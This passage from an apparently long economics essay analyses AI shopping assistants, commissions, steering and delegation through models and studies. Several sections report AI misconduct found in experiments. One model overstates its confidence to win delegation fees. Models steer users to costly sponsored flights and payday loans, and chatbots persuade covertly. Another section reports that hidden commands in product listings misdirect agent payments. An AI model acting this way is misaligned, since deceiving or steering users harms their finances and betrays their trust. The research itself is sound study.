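An intermediary can also profit by making people search longer than they need to. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) opens with the examples of supermarkets that put milk and bread at the back and magazines that bury their tables of contents among the advertisements.

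In the model, each shopper would prefer one of two stores but doesn't know which. The intermediary knows, and earns money whenever a shopper visits either one. If it sends her to the wrong store first, she may buy something there and then go on to the right one, so the intermediary earns twice. But every visit takes effort, and the shoppers who mind that effort most will stop using an intermediary that often misdirects them.

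Suppose a visit is worth 10 to a shopper at her favourite store and 2 at the other, before subtracting the effort of the visit. That effort is spread evenly across shoppers from 0 to 10. The intermediary earns 1 when a shopper visits her favourite store and 2 when she visits the other. If it always sends shoppers to their favourite store first, it earns 1.4 per shopper. If it sends them to the other store first a quarter of the time, 16% of shoppers leave, but its earnings rise to 1.56. A shopper whose effort is 5 per visit ends up with 4.25, down from 5.

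A shopping assistant can do something similar, for example by showing the user a phone case and an insurance policy before it completes her order.

Charging shoppers for access usually makes diversion less attractive, because the intermediary also loses the fee when a shopper leaves. *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) reaches the same conclusion for platforms. In the phone plan example, a fee could replace steering entirely, but in the earlier paper it often can't. Even after paying for access, a shopper has no reason to visit a second store for the intermediary's benefit, so the intermediary can still gain by sending her to the wrong store first to get her to visit both.

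Diversion isn't always bad for shoppers overall. When it sends stores more visitors who are only half interested, the stores have to lower their prices to sell to them. Hagiu and Jullien show that an intermediary may divert people partly to bring prices down, since lower prices attract more shoppers.

### What competition changes

Suppose two designers offer equally good phone plan assistants, and users can see how often each one steers. Users prefer the one that steers less, so each designer gains by steering slightly less than the other, until neither steers at all. Both still earn a commission on the contracts where plan B is better. Competition pushes down open fees in the same way, and the user keeps most of the 1.5.

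If users can't see p, a designer doesn't attract customers by steering less. Designers then compete on price and convenience, and an honest one may go out of business. Suppose running an assistant costs its designer 0.9 per contract and the commission is 1. An honest designer earns 0.5 in commissions on average, so it has to charge 0.4 to break even. A designer that steers with p = 0.8 earns 0.9 and can give its assistant away. A user who can't tell the two apart takes the free one. She saves 0.4 but loses 1.6 through worse choices, which leaves her with 9.9, less than she would get by guessing.

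Suspicious users may stop delegating altogether. Once a user has delegated, every steered pick earns the designer another commission, so if she can't detect steering, she should expect it every time. That would leave her with 9.5, so she guesses instead of delegating, and even an honest designer loses her business. Hagiu and Jullien find the same problem with guidance to stores. If shoppers can't observe its accuracy but reason correctly about the intermediary's incentives, useful guidance can't last, so the intermediary gains by publicly committing to it.

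Concern for reputation can somewhat discourage designers from steering users toward options that benefit the designer, when the purchase is one people make often. It has less effect on mortgages, which people rarely take out, and even with phone plans a user may mistake a steered recommendation for an honest error.

Even visible steering may survive competition, depending on whom the intermediaries compete for. Hagiu and Jullien compare two extreme cases. If every store is available through every intermediary and each shopper uses only one, intermediaries compete for shoppers and send them straight to their favourite store. If shoppers use several intermediaries and each store joins only one, intermediaries compete for stores, which generally profit from some diversion, so guidance could be even worse than under a monopoly. They only sketch this argument and leave the full analysis to later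 work. Assistants seem closer to the first case, since setting one up takes effort and most sellers will deal with any of them.

### Sellers who change their prices

So far, the plans' prices have not depended on who chooses. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models sellers who set prices knowing that software will choose. Three products differ in quality, and a shopping platform hosts two of them and takes a fixed share of the revenue from each. Without an assistant, shoppers compare only the two hosted products and give too much weight to either price or quality, whichever differs more in percentage terms. In equilibrium this is always price, so sellers have to keep prices low.

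An assistant with full delegation considers all three products and picks the best one for the shopper at current prices, so there is no steering. Introducing the assistant pushes prices down because the hosted sellers face an extra competitor. But the assistant also gives quality its full weight, which lets a seller with a better product charge more. This second effect is sometimes stronger, in which case prices rise.

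Here is an example calculated from their formulas. The products have qualities of 10, 8 and 2, and the platform hosts the best two. Shoppers would pay between $0 and $100 per unit of quality, with every amount equally common, but when they compare products themselves, they give quality half the weight they should. When the assistant takes over, the best product's price rises from about $63 to $124, and the second's from $25 to $47. The average shopper's surplus (the value of a purchase to her minus its price) falls from about $438 to $393, while the platform's income nearly doubles.

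A shopper can't avoid this loss by choosing for herself, because sellers charge everyone the same price. The test for delegating doesn't reveal the loss either. If every phone plan became 2 more expensive, guessing would get the user 8 and an honest assistant would get her 9.5. She should still delegate, even though she would have got 10 by guessing before prices rose.

Shoppers can also gain in this model. If the third product is nearly as good as the second, competition from it may hold prices down. The losses depend on the assumption that people give price too much weight when they shop for themselves. In the example, shoppers lose if they had been giving quality less than about 98% of its proper weight, and otherwise they gain slightly. But people who overlook hidden charges give price too little weight, and an assistant that counted those charges might well force prices down.

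Guo and colleagues also study an assistant that shows the shopper its two best picks and lets her choose. Suppose the platform hosts the best and worst products, and she used to buy the best. The assistant now shows her the best and the middle one, and correctly ranks the best first. The best product has become cheaper, but its extra quality now looks expensive beside the middle product, so she switches. She may lose more in quality than she saves. Shoppers as a group gain in this case, but the shortlist leaves some worse off even though it includes the right choice. Full delegation avoids this mistake because the shopper never compares the products.

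### Assistants that overstate their confidence

A designer that earns money each time a user delegates can profit just by making her think the assistant is better than it is, even if the designer doesn't care which plan she gets. With c at 2 and d at 0.3, she should not use an assistant that errs 40% of the time, but she will if she believes it errs only 10%.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model delegation over two rounds in *The Confidence Game*. Before each task, the assistant reports high or low confidence, and the user decides whether to delegate or do the task herself. The assistant earns a fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She finds out how well it performs only if she delegates.

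Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by behaving differently. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when the assistant failed after reporting high confidence. The assistant could therefore claim high confidence on a task it expected to fail, earn the fee and keep its reputation. How often it does this depends on how much it values the next fee and whether her trust would survive a failure.

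In one experiment, a language model played the assistant and was told how likely it was to succeed. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. Where theory predicted that it would always bluff, it bluffed about 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

The researchers also gave the model real mathematics questions and had it judge its own chances of answering correctly. Its average confidence was already about 10 percentage points above its accuracy. When it played the game, the gap grew to 19 points, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

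Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains from delegation if the model reported as it did in the first experiment. Knowing exactly how the model misreports would let her recover only 29% of that loss. She could not recover the rest, however sceptically she read the reports, because they no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones well enough.

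The experiment shows how a model behaves when delegation is rewarded, but not how often designers create that incentive. They might do so by accident. Arghal and colleagues point out that training models on human feedback, a standard practice, can make them manipulative and flattering.

### Data and market power

A designer can also profit from what the assistant learns about the user. Suppose the assistant never steers, but the designer tells the seller of plan B whenever the plan suits her. The seller then raises her price by slightly less than 3. Plan B is now worth just over 10 to her, so the assistant correctly picks it. On average she ends up with about 10, no more than she would have got at the old prices by guessing, and the seller takes in about 1.5 more per contract, which it can share with the designer. Testing the assistant for mistakes would not reveal this, because it always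 picks the best plan at the prices she faces. The sellers in Guo and colleagues' model can't do this because they don't know what each shopper is willing to pay.

A designer with more market power can take more from the user by steering, charging fees or selling data. A user who put an effort of 5 into setting up an assistant would have to repeat that effort to switch to a rival, which amounts to 0.25 per contract over twenty contracts. Her current designer can therefore take up to 0.25 more per contract than the rival would, either as a fee or by steering with p higher by 0.125.

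The designer can also earn money from market power over sellers. If most users choose through one assistant, sellers may have to pay its designer to reach them. If every seller pays the same amount, the payments needn't affect which plan the assistant picks, but sellers may raise their prices to cover them, including for people who choose for themselves.

A designer with more power may steer users less. Hagiu and Jullien compare an intermediary that controls all access to stores with one that only gives optional recommendations. Under their assumptions, when both can charge fees, the intermediary that controls access diverts shoppers less often because it can charge more for access. Its users may get better guidance but still pay more overall.

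### Sunstein's choice engines

Despite these risks, Cass Sunstein argues that such tools, which he calls "choice engines" in *Brave New World?* (2024), could do people a great deal of good. A user describes herself and what she wants, such as a laptop under $1,200 that weighs less than three pounds, and the engine recommends one or more options. It may or may not use AI. Most choice engines only advise, but an employer that automatically enrols its staff in a suitable pension plan and lets them opt out is using something close to one.

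Sunstein's case begins with mistakes that hurt the people who make them. A buyer may refuse to pay $800 more for a car that would save $8,000 in fuel over ten years, because the price is due now and the savings come later. In a study he cites by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. Sunstein acknowledges that other studies find buyers do pay attention to fuel costs. A choice engine can show the buyer each car's total lifetime cost.

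A choice engine can also give different people different recommendations. It can recommend a small electric car to one buyer and a large petrol car to another, and both remain free to ignore it. By contrast, calorie labels seem to influence people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help, and a ban on a product hurts those who have good reason to want it.

Sunstein warns that the people who design choice engines may be "self-interested or malevolent", and may exploit users' ignorance and biases instead of correcting them. They could, for example, enrol workers in high-fee pension plans. To see how easily this might happen, Sunstein asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. The guide's tactics included showing buyers even more expensive cars first, quoting the monthly payment instead of the price, and adding an unattractive third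 option to make the target car look good. The guide also contained remarks about ethics, which a designer could delete. Sunstein concludes that choice engines need legal safeguards.

A designer can use the same knowledge to help a user or to exploit her, and it can take more from her if she chooses badly on her own. Suppose an introductory discount always tempts her into plan B when she guesses. Guessing then gets her only 9.5 on average, so an honest assistant would gain her 2 instead of 1.5. But if c is 2 or more, a designer could also steer her into plan B whenever it is the worse plan, and she would be no worse off than if she had chosen for herself.

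## Do assistants steer choices in practice?

A designer that could profit from steering may still choose not to, for fear of a lawsuit or damage to its reputation. Its assistant may fail to follow instructions to steer, or may favour some products without anyone intending it. Human advisers who earn commissions have had the same incentive to steer for much longer, so their behaviour is a useful baseline.

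### Human advisers on commission

*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) reports an experiment in which trained auditors visited financial advisers and presented different investment portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that was profitable for the adviser, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others, such as one made up of index funds with very low fees, ran against the adviser's interests.

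The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified portfolio of low-fee index funds. An adviser who cared only about the client would have discouraged return-chasing and left the index funds alone. The advice to leave the low-fee funds is the strongest sign of steering, because those clients had little to gain from a change. It does not prove a motive, since some advisers may sincerely believe in active funds, but clients who follow the advice pay the higher fees whatever the motive.

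The losses are hard for clients to see. ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018) puts the cost of conflicts of interest in financial investment at $17 billion a year for Americans, with individual returns about 1% lower. Over thirty years, $100,000 grows to about $574,000 at 6% a year, but only to about $432,000 at 5%. A client who earns 5% sees that her savings have quadrupled, but not what they would have been at 6%.

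In a statement to Congress, Schoar added that poorly informed customers can make it hard for honest advisers to compete, because other advisers may lure those customers away with exaggerated claims. An honest designer has the same problem if users can't tell its assistant from one that steers their choices.

### How assistants earn money

AI companies charge many of their users a subscription, but some also earn money from sellers. Google put advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in May 2025, and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, they were reportedly bringing in money at a rate of about $100 million a year (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*).

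Other companies have built assistants to sell their own products or those on their platforms. Amazon has a shopping assistant, and Expedia and Booking.com have travel assistants.

Assistants have also started to handle payments. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that people would be able to buy products inside ChatGPT. Google has worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a payment system for AI agents. The system uses digitally signed "mandates", which record what the user has authorised. A mandate can prove that the user authorised a phone plan under a certain price, but not that the assistant picked the best one.

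These sources of income give designers different incentives. A subscription brings in the same amount whichever plan the assistant picks, so it works like the open fee that makes steering unnecessary. An advertisement changes the answer if it is part of the text, but need not if it is displayed alongside. A fee that merchants pay on each sale works like a commission, so the designer earns more if the assistant buys plan B instead of keeping plan A. A company that takes a share of every payment has no reason to prefer one seller over another, but it earns more when users spend more. One designer can have several of these incentives at once, for example by charging both a subscription and merchant fees.

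### What models do when told to favour sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when the company that runs them and the user want different things. They told each model it was a booking assistant for a site that had sponsorship deals with certain airlines, and suggested, without insisting, that it prioritise those airlines. A user then asked for a flight, and the model had to recommend either a sponsored one or a similar one that was much cheaper.

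Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The sponsored flight offered no added benefit for its higher price, even to rich travellers, for whom price may well matter less.

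Maier and colleagues repeated the test on two older OpenAI models and ten models that anyone can download. The sponsored flight cost $1,200–1,500 and the other cost $500–700. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with individual rates from 17% to 81%. The midpoints of the two price ranges differ by $750, so a user who accepted every recommendation from these ten models would overpay by about $350 per booking on average.

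These rates depend on how researchers measure them. Maier and colleagues first measured a sponsored rate of only 4.7%, because the model grading the answers often ran out of space before producing a grade.

When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the steering rate fell from 47% to 1% for the ten downloadable models and from 53% to zero for the two from OpenAI. This may work less well for phone plans. A table of flights shows the price difference that should decide the choice, but a table of contract terms does not show the user's habits, and whether plan B suits her depends on them. A designer could also instruct its assistant to leave facts out of the table.

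The most worrying result concerns payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote such lenders, then had a user describe financial distress. The two OpenAI models mentioned a lender or a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the others did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts include warnings against the loans. The researchers checked 30 replies and estimated that less than 2% were warnings, but a sample of 30 is only large enough to rule out a rate above about 10%. Even at that rate, most of the mentions must have been promotion.

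### Do people follow the recommendation?

These tests had no real user who could refuse the recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 frequent e-book readers and let each choose a book from a real catalogue. They randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models.

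| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

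Picking at random would lead to a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference to that rate, but active persuasion by the chatbot roughly tripled it. The labels helped people recognise promotion, but the share who chose sponsored books fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot persuaded fewer people when it had to hide what it was doing, but they still chose sponsored books much more often than people using the search page.

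The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect choices, but it doesn't show that participants ended up with worse books. The sponsored titles were selected at random, so they were as good on average as the rest. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as the others. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. A designer that promotes whatever earns the highest commission would probably do more harm, since sellers have most reason to pay for promoting products that people would not otherwise choose.

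In all three studies, the researchers wrote the instructions that told the models to steer people's choices. The results show that many models comply and that people often go along with the steering. They do not show that OpenAI, Google or any other designer gives its assistant such instructions, so covert steering by a commercial assistant is still only a possible harm.

### Accidental biases

An assistant can also choose badly without being told to. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products of one type, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. They asked three models to buy one for a typical person. For each type of product, they made 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags.

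They then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. In their model, every product j has a score Uⱼ, which adds up the effects of its features, and the assistant picks it with probability

exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)).

For GPT-4.1, a "Sponsored" tag lowers a product's score by 0.248, which multiplies its odds by exp(−0.248), or 0.78. A product that GPT-4.1 would otherwise buy 10% of the time then sells 8% of the time. Here are the effects of several changes on a product that starts at 10%:

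| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models penalised products that the shop labelled as sponsored, but many favoured sponsored flights when the company running the assistant suggested it. An assistant may therefore protect users from a shop's advertising and still steer them towards sponsored options when the company running it suggests doing so.

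Position strongly affected which products the models chose, although it is unrelated to quality when the order is random. All three models preferred the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the bias, which remained when they read a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

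An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top. A user's test results from before the update might no longer have been valid.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials in which one of 17 models chose between two products. In some trials they added a line of text to one product, such as that it was a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. They also had 30 people choose between the same pairs. The added text raised the chance that a product was chosen by about 10 percentage points among people and 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4. A higher rating raised it by more than 40 points for most of the models and by 5 points among people, too small an effect to distinguish from chance.

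A strong response to such cues can be reasonable. If two products have the same rating, most users would want the cheaper one, and "buy one, get one free" is a real benefit. The effect of viewing order is better evidence of error. When the products had equal ratings, order significantly affected 13 of the 17 models. Most of these favoured the product they saw second, but GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first. People showed only a small order effect. However, they judged only pairs whose ratings could differ, and order significantly affected only four models on those pairs.

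Stating a preference changed the models' choices substantially. When Cherep and colleagues told a model that the user distrusted expert recommendations, lines of text like the Wirecutter one lost nearly all their influence. But the models tended to treat a stated preference as an overriding rule, so a user who mentions a tight budget may get the cheapest product even if a much better one costs only slightly more.

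Assistants may soon bargain with sellers' software as well as read product pages. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' assistants exchange messages with agents for restaurants and building contractors. When the assistants received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With a more realistic search tool, raising the number of results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gains by 4% for GPT-4o and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

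One reason is that the assistants accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. Simon's house seller also takes the first acceptable offer, but the seller may have to wait weeks for another buyer, while an assistant can get two more proposals in a few seconds.

An assistant that takes whichever offer arrives first, plan A or plan B, does no better than a coin toss if the order is random. If the seller of plan B invests in faster software and always replies first, the user always gets plan B, which is worse for her on average.

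An accidental bias can become steering once somebody profits from it. A shop can sell the positions that assistants favour, and sellers can tailor their product descriptions to assistants. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite a single product's description to appeal to the assistant, without inventing features. On average, a rewrite raised the product's market share by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the assistant. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone case's share by nearly 24 points.

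Some sellers may lie. Bansal and colleagues let businesses add fake awards or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but GPT-4o sometimes sent every payment to the dishonest business.

These experiments measured the errors that models released by 2025 made in simulated shops. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models made fewer simple mistakes, such as missing the cheapest of several identical products, so current assistants may do better. Price and rating gaps also tend to be larger in real shops than in the hardest tests, which makes the right choice easier to identify.

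### Values that the developer builds in

An assistant may also refuse to recommend something that the user would have good reason to choose. Companies train their models to be safe and honest and to avoid harm, and a business that uses such a model can't undo this training by rewording its requests. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) uses the title phrase for the range of recommendations a model can still make after this training.

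Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor the levels or stop and look for the source. Each dilemma had one option that fitted the developer's values and another that served the company's commercial interests. Park asked each model 50 times with neutral wording, then added pressure, for example by saying the company was close to bankruptcy.

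GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the option that matched the developer's values when the wording was neutral. Pressure changed GPT-5 mini's majority recommendation in 25% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 1.7%. Neither model changed its recommendation in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

To isolate the effect of training, Park compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, from before and after it was trained to follow instructions and respect the developer's values. When a version initially favoured the option in line with those values, pressure reversed its recommendation in 67% of dilemmas for the earlier version and 9% for the later one.

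Park measures how far a model would have to move with a standard formula for the distance between two sets of probabilities. If a model normally picks an option with probability p, the distance to an even split is

d = −½ ln(4p(1 − p)).

This is 0.51 when p is 0.9, 1.61 when p is 0.99 and 2.76 when p is 0.999. A recommendation is harder for the user to change the more firmly training has fixed it, and the difficulty rises steeply as p approaches 1.

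However, the comparison between the two Llama versions exaggerates the effect of values. Before training, the model picked its preferred option only 58% of the time on average, so a little pressure could change its choice. Some of its flexibility was probably just indecision. The training also taught the model to follow instructions, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the values it learned.

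Training also changed which group the model put first when asked to rank those affected by a business decision. The earlier Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time. A company that uses the trained model for advice also adopts these priorities, probably without knowing it.

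This kind of bias differs from commercial steering because no seller pays for it, and it often protects people. Many users would welcome an assistant that insisted on stopping a contaminated production line. Firmer values might also have kept the models in the flight experiments from promoting payday loans. But a user whose priorities differ from the developer's may get worse recommendations without knowing that the assistant ruled out other options. Park measured this bias in business decisions, and it is unclear whether it also affects ordinary shopping.

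### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A designer might also try to change what an assistant's users want. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this in everyday use. The researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built, starting four weeks before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

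The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The estimated shift from covert persuasion was 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero.

This is largely because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. When the subject came up, the chatbot made a brief remark instead of a sustained argument. The estimated effect on people who received at least one of these remarks was twice as large, but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

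Users of the covert chatbot also rated it slightly more biased than users of the ordinary one rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would probably influence users more, but it would also be easier to catch. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

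These results are reassuring about political opinions, but much less so about delegated purchases. A user who wants a phone plan raises the subject herself, so the assistant has an immediate opportunity to steer her choice. In the book experiment, participants had also come to choose a product, and 61% of those who used the persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored book.

An assistant that makes the choice itself doesn't have to persuade the user, so she never hears an argument that might seem biased to her. In the book experiment, 39% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot still chose an unsponsored book. An assistant with full discretion could have ordered a sponsored one for them.

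Nobody has measured how much money users lose when assistants steer their choices. The flights and shops in the experiments were simulated, and the readers did not pay for their books. There is an estimate of the yearly loss from steering by human advisers, but none for commercial AI assistants.

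## Do people delegate the right decisions?

A steering assistant harms only the people who use it, so their losses depend on which decisions they hand over and to which assistants. The test for delegating assumes the user knows how often an assistant errs, how much effort it takes to use, and what it optimizes for. In experiments, people misjudge all three. They also keep some decisions that they know an algorithm would make better.

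### Paying to stay in control

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, measured how much money people give up to make a choice themselves. Fifty participants first picked between two shapes 120 times. Each pick won either £10 or nothing in half the rounds, and lost either £10 or nothing in the other half. Participants looked for a rule that made some shapes better, but the results were random, so nobody could expect to pick the better shape more than half the time.

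In the next 120 rounds, participants could hand the choice to an algorithm after seeing its success rate and fee. Someone picking alone in a winning round could expect £5. Delegating was worth more than that in half the rounds and less in the other half, so a person who cared only about money would have delegated half the time. Participants delegated 29% of the time. They kept the choice in about 47% of the rounds where delegating would have paid, and delegated in only 5% of the rounds where it would not have.

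Overconfidence explains a little of this, since participants thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time. Even allowing for that, delegating had to pay about £2.50 more than they expected to win alone before they were as likely to delegate as not. In the losing rounds the figure was about £3.50. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this extra amount a control premium. An assistant that is wrong one time in ten leaves the phone plan user 0.85 better off than guessing would, so a control premium of more than 0.85 would stop her from using it.

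This may not be a mistake. On average, participants estimated quite accurately how well they had delegated, and the researchers conclude that participants knowingly gave up money. If so, they value control, and the test for delegating should count that in favour of choosing alone. But the average can be accurate even if many individual estimates are not, and the correlation between people's estimates and their performance was modest. Picking a shape also takes almost no effort, so participants had little to gain from delegating except money, and some may have enjoyed the game. The researchers expect people to value control less when choosing is unpleasant, as it usually is when it involves reading a phone contract.

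People become more reluctant as an assistant gains power. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics. Three AI advisers responded to each one. Using a questionnaire about the participant's values, the researchers had matched one adviser to the participant's likely decision, one to the likely reasons and one to both. Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks. They rejected all three 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, and refusing to let software settle a moral question is not clearly an error. (Some people object to delegating such questions on principle.)

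### Overrating the match with one's own choices

A user who is willing to delegate has to predict what the assistant will do. In January 2025, He and colleagues tested how well 300 Americans could predict the choices of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had released the year before. Participants first made nine choices with small sums at stake. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose, on average, when acting for a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction that came within 10%. Here are four of the problems:

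| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are as good as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

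(In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate.)

Participants expected GPT-4o to choose much as people do. He and colleagues measure the gap between the average human choice and the model's choice, then calculate how much of it the average prediction covers. When the stranger received double, the gap was 35 tokens and the prediction covered less than 4, or about 10%. Across the nine problems, the share ranged from 8% to 20%. It was 15% for the bet, but only because the formula ignores direction. Participants thought GPT-4o would bet more than people do, and it bet much less.

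Participants also expected GPT-4o to share their tastes. In the problems about giving, a participant who gave 10 tokens more than another typically predicted that GPT-4o would give 3.5 to 5 tokens more, although everyone was predicting the same number. Generous participants also predicted more generosity in a tenth problem that they had not faced, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers.

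That September, 300 other people predicted their fellow participants' choices. They projected their own tastes onto people about as strongly as the first group had onto GPT-4o, but their average predictions were much more accurate. When the stranger received one token for each token given, they expected participants to give 24 tokens on average, and the actual average was 20. The first group had expected GPT-4o to give 32, and it gave 49. Projection causes smaller errors in predictions about people because the average person resembles other people.

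Newer models may make choices more like people's, which would shrink the gap. But He et al. expect people to keep projecting their own tastes onto the models, because that habit does not depend on what the models choose.

Experiments with newer models also suggest that people are poor judges of how well an assistant represents them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions describing their preferences. Two AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's choices from 13 new pairs. One agent saw only the person's earlier choices, and the other saw only the instructions. The agent that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent that saw the instructions was right 71% of the time. Results with GPT-5.4 were similar.

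Participants also decided which agent should choose for them, and they picked the better one no more often than chance. They greatly overestimated the difference between the two. On average, it was less than half a choice in thirteen, so picking the wrong agent usually did them little harm. Two past choices gave the agent as much information as a written prompt. For someone setting up an assistant, showing it a few old phone contracts may take less effort than describing what she wants, and work as well.

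People who help to design an assistant do not necessarily judge it better. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) studied people who had helped to build AI agents to represent their views. An independent check did not always confirm their impression that the agent matched them. One participant thought an agent had captured their opinion well, although it scored poorly against the opinion they had stated. The study suggests that this resembles the way people read a vague horoscope as a description of themselves.

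### How a better assistant can do more harm

In He and colleagues' model, a donor's loss is the square of the difference between her donation and the right amount. Suppose her average loss from guessing is 9, investigating the charity would take too much effort, and her tastes are average. If she uses an assistant that always gives b too much, her loss is b². If she perceives only a fraction r of its bias, she expects a loss of (rb)².

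Suppose she perceives only half of the assistant's bias. If the bias is 6.1, she perceives 3.05 and expects to lose 9.3 by delegating, so she guesses instead and loses 9. The designer then reduces the bias to 5.9. She now perceives a bias of 2.95 and expects to lose only 8.7, so she delegates and actually loses 34.8.

With accurate beliefs, she would use neither version. Delegating beats guessing only when the bias is below 3, so she would be better off without the assistant at any bias between 3 and 6. If she perceived only a tenth of the bias, which is closer to what He and colleagues measured, the harmful range would be 3 to 30. She would probably notice a mistake as large as 30 if she ever learned the right amount.

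Projecting her own tastes onto the assistant can mislead her in the same way. Suppose the assistant always makes the best choice for an average person, but she wants to give 4.9 more than that. If she thinks the assistant shares 40% of this difference, she expects its choice to be off by 2.94, for a loss of 8.6. Guessing would lose 9, so she delegates, and she actually loses 24. A user with slightly more unusual tastes, who wants to give 5.1 more than average, expects to lose 9.4 by delegating, so she guesses and loses only 9.

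The same misperception makes steering more profitable. If the phone plan user perceives only half of p, the probability that her assistant picks plan B when plan A is better, she will accept up to twice as much steering:

| c | Highest p she accepts if she perceives all of it | Highest p she accepts if she perceives half | What she gets at the second limit | What she would get by choosing alone |
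|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 9.5 | 10 |

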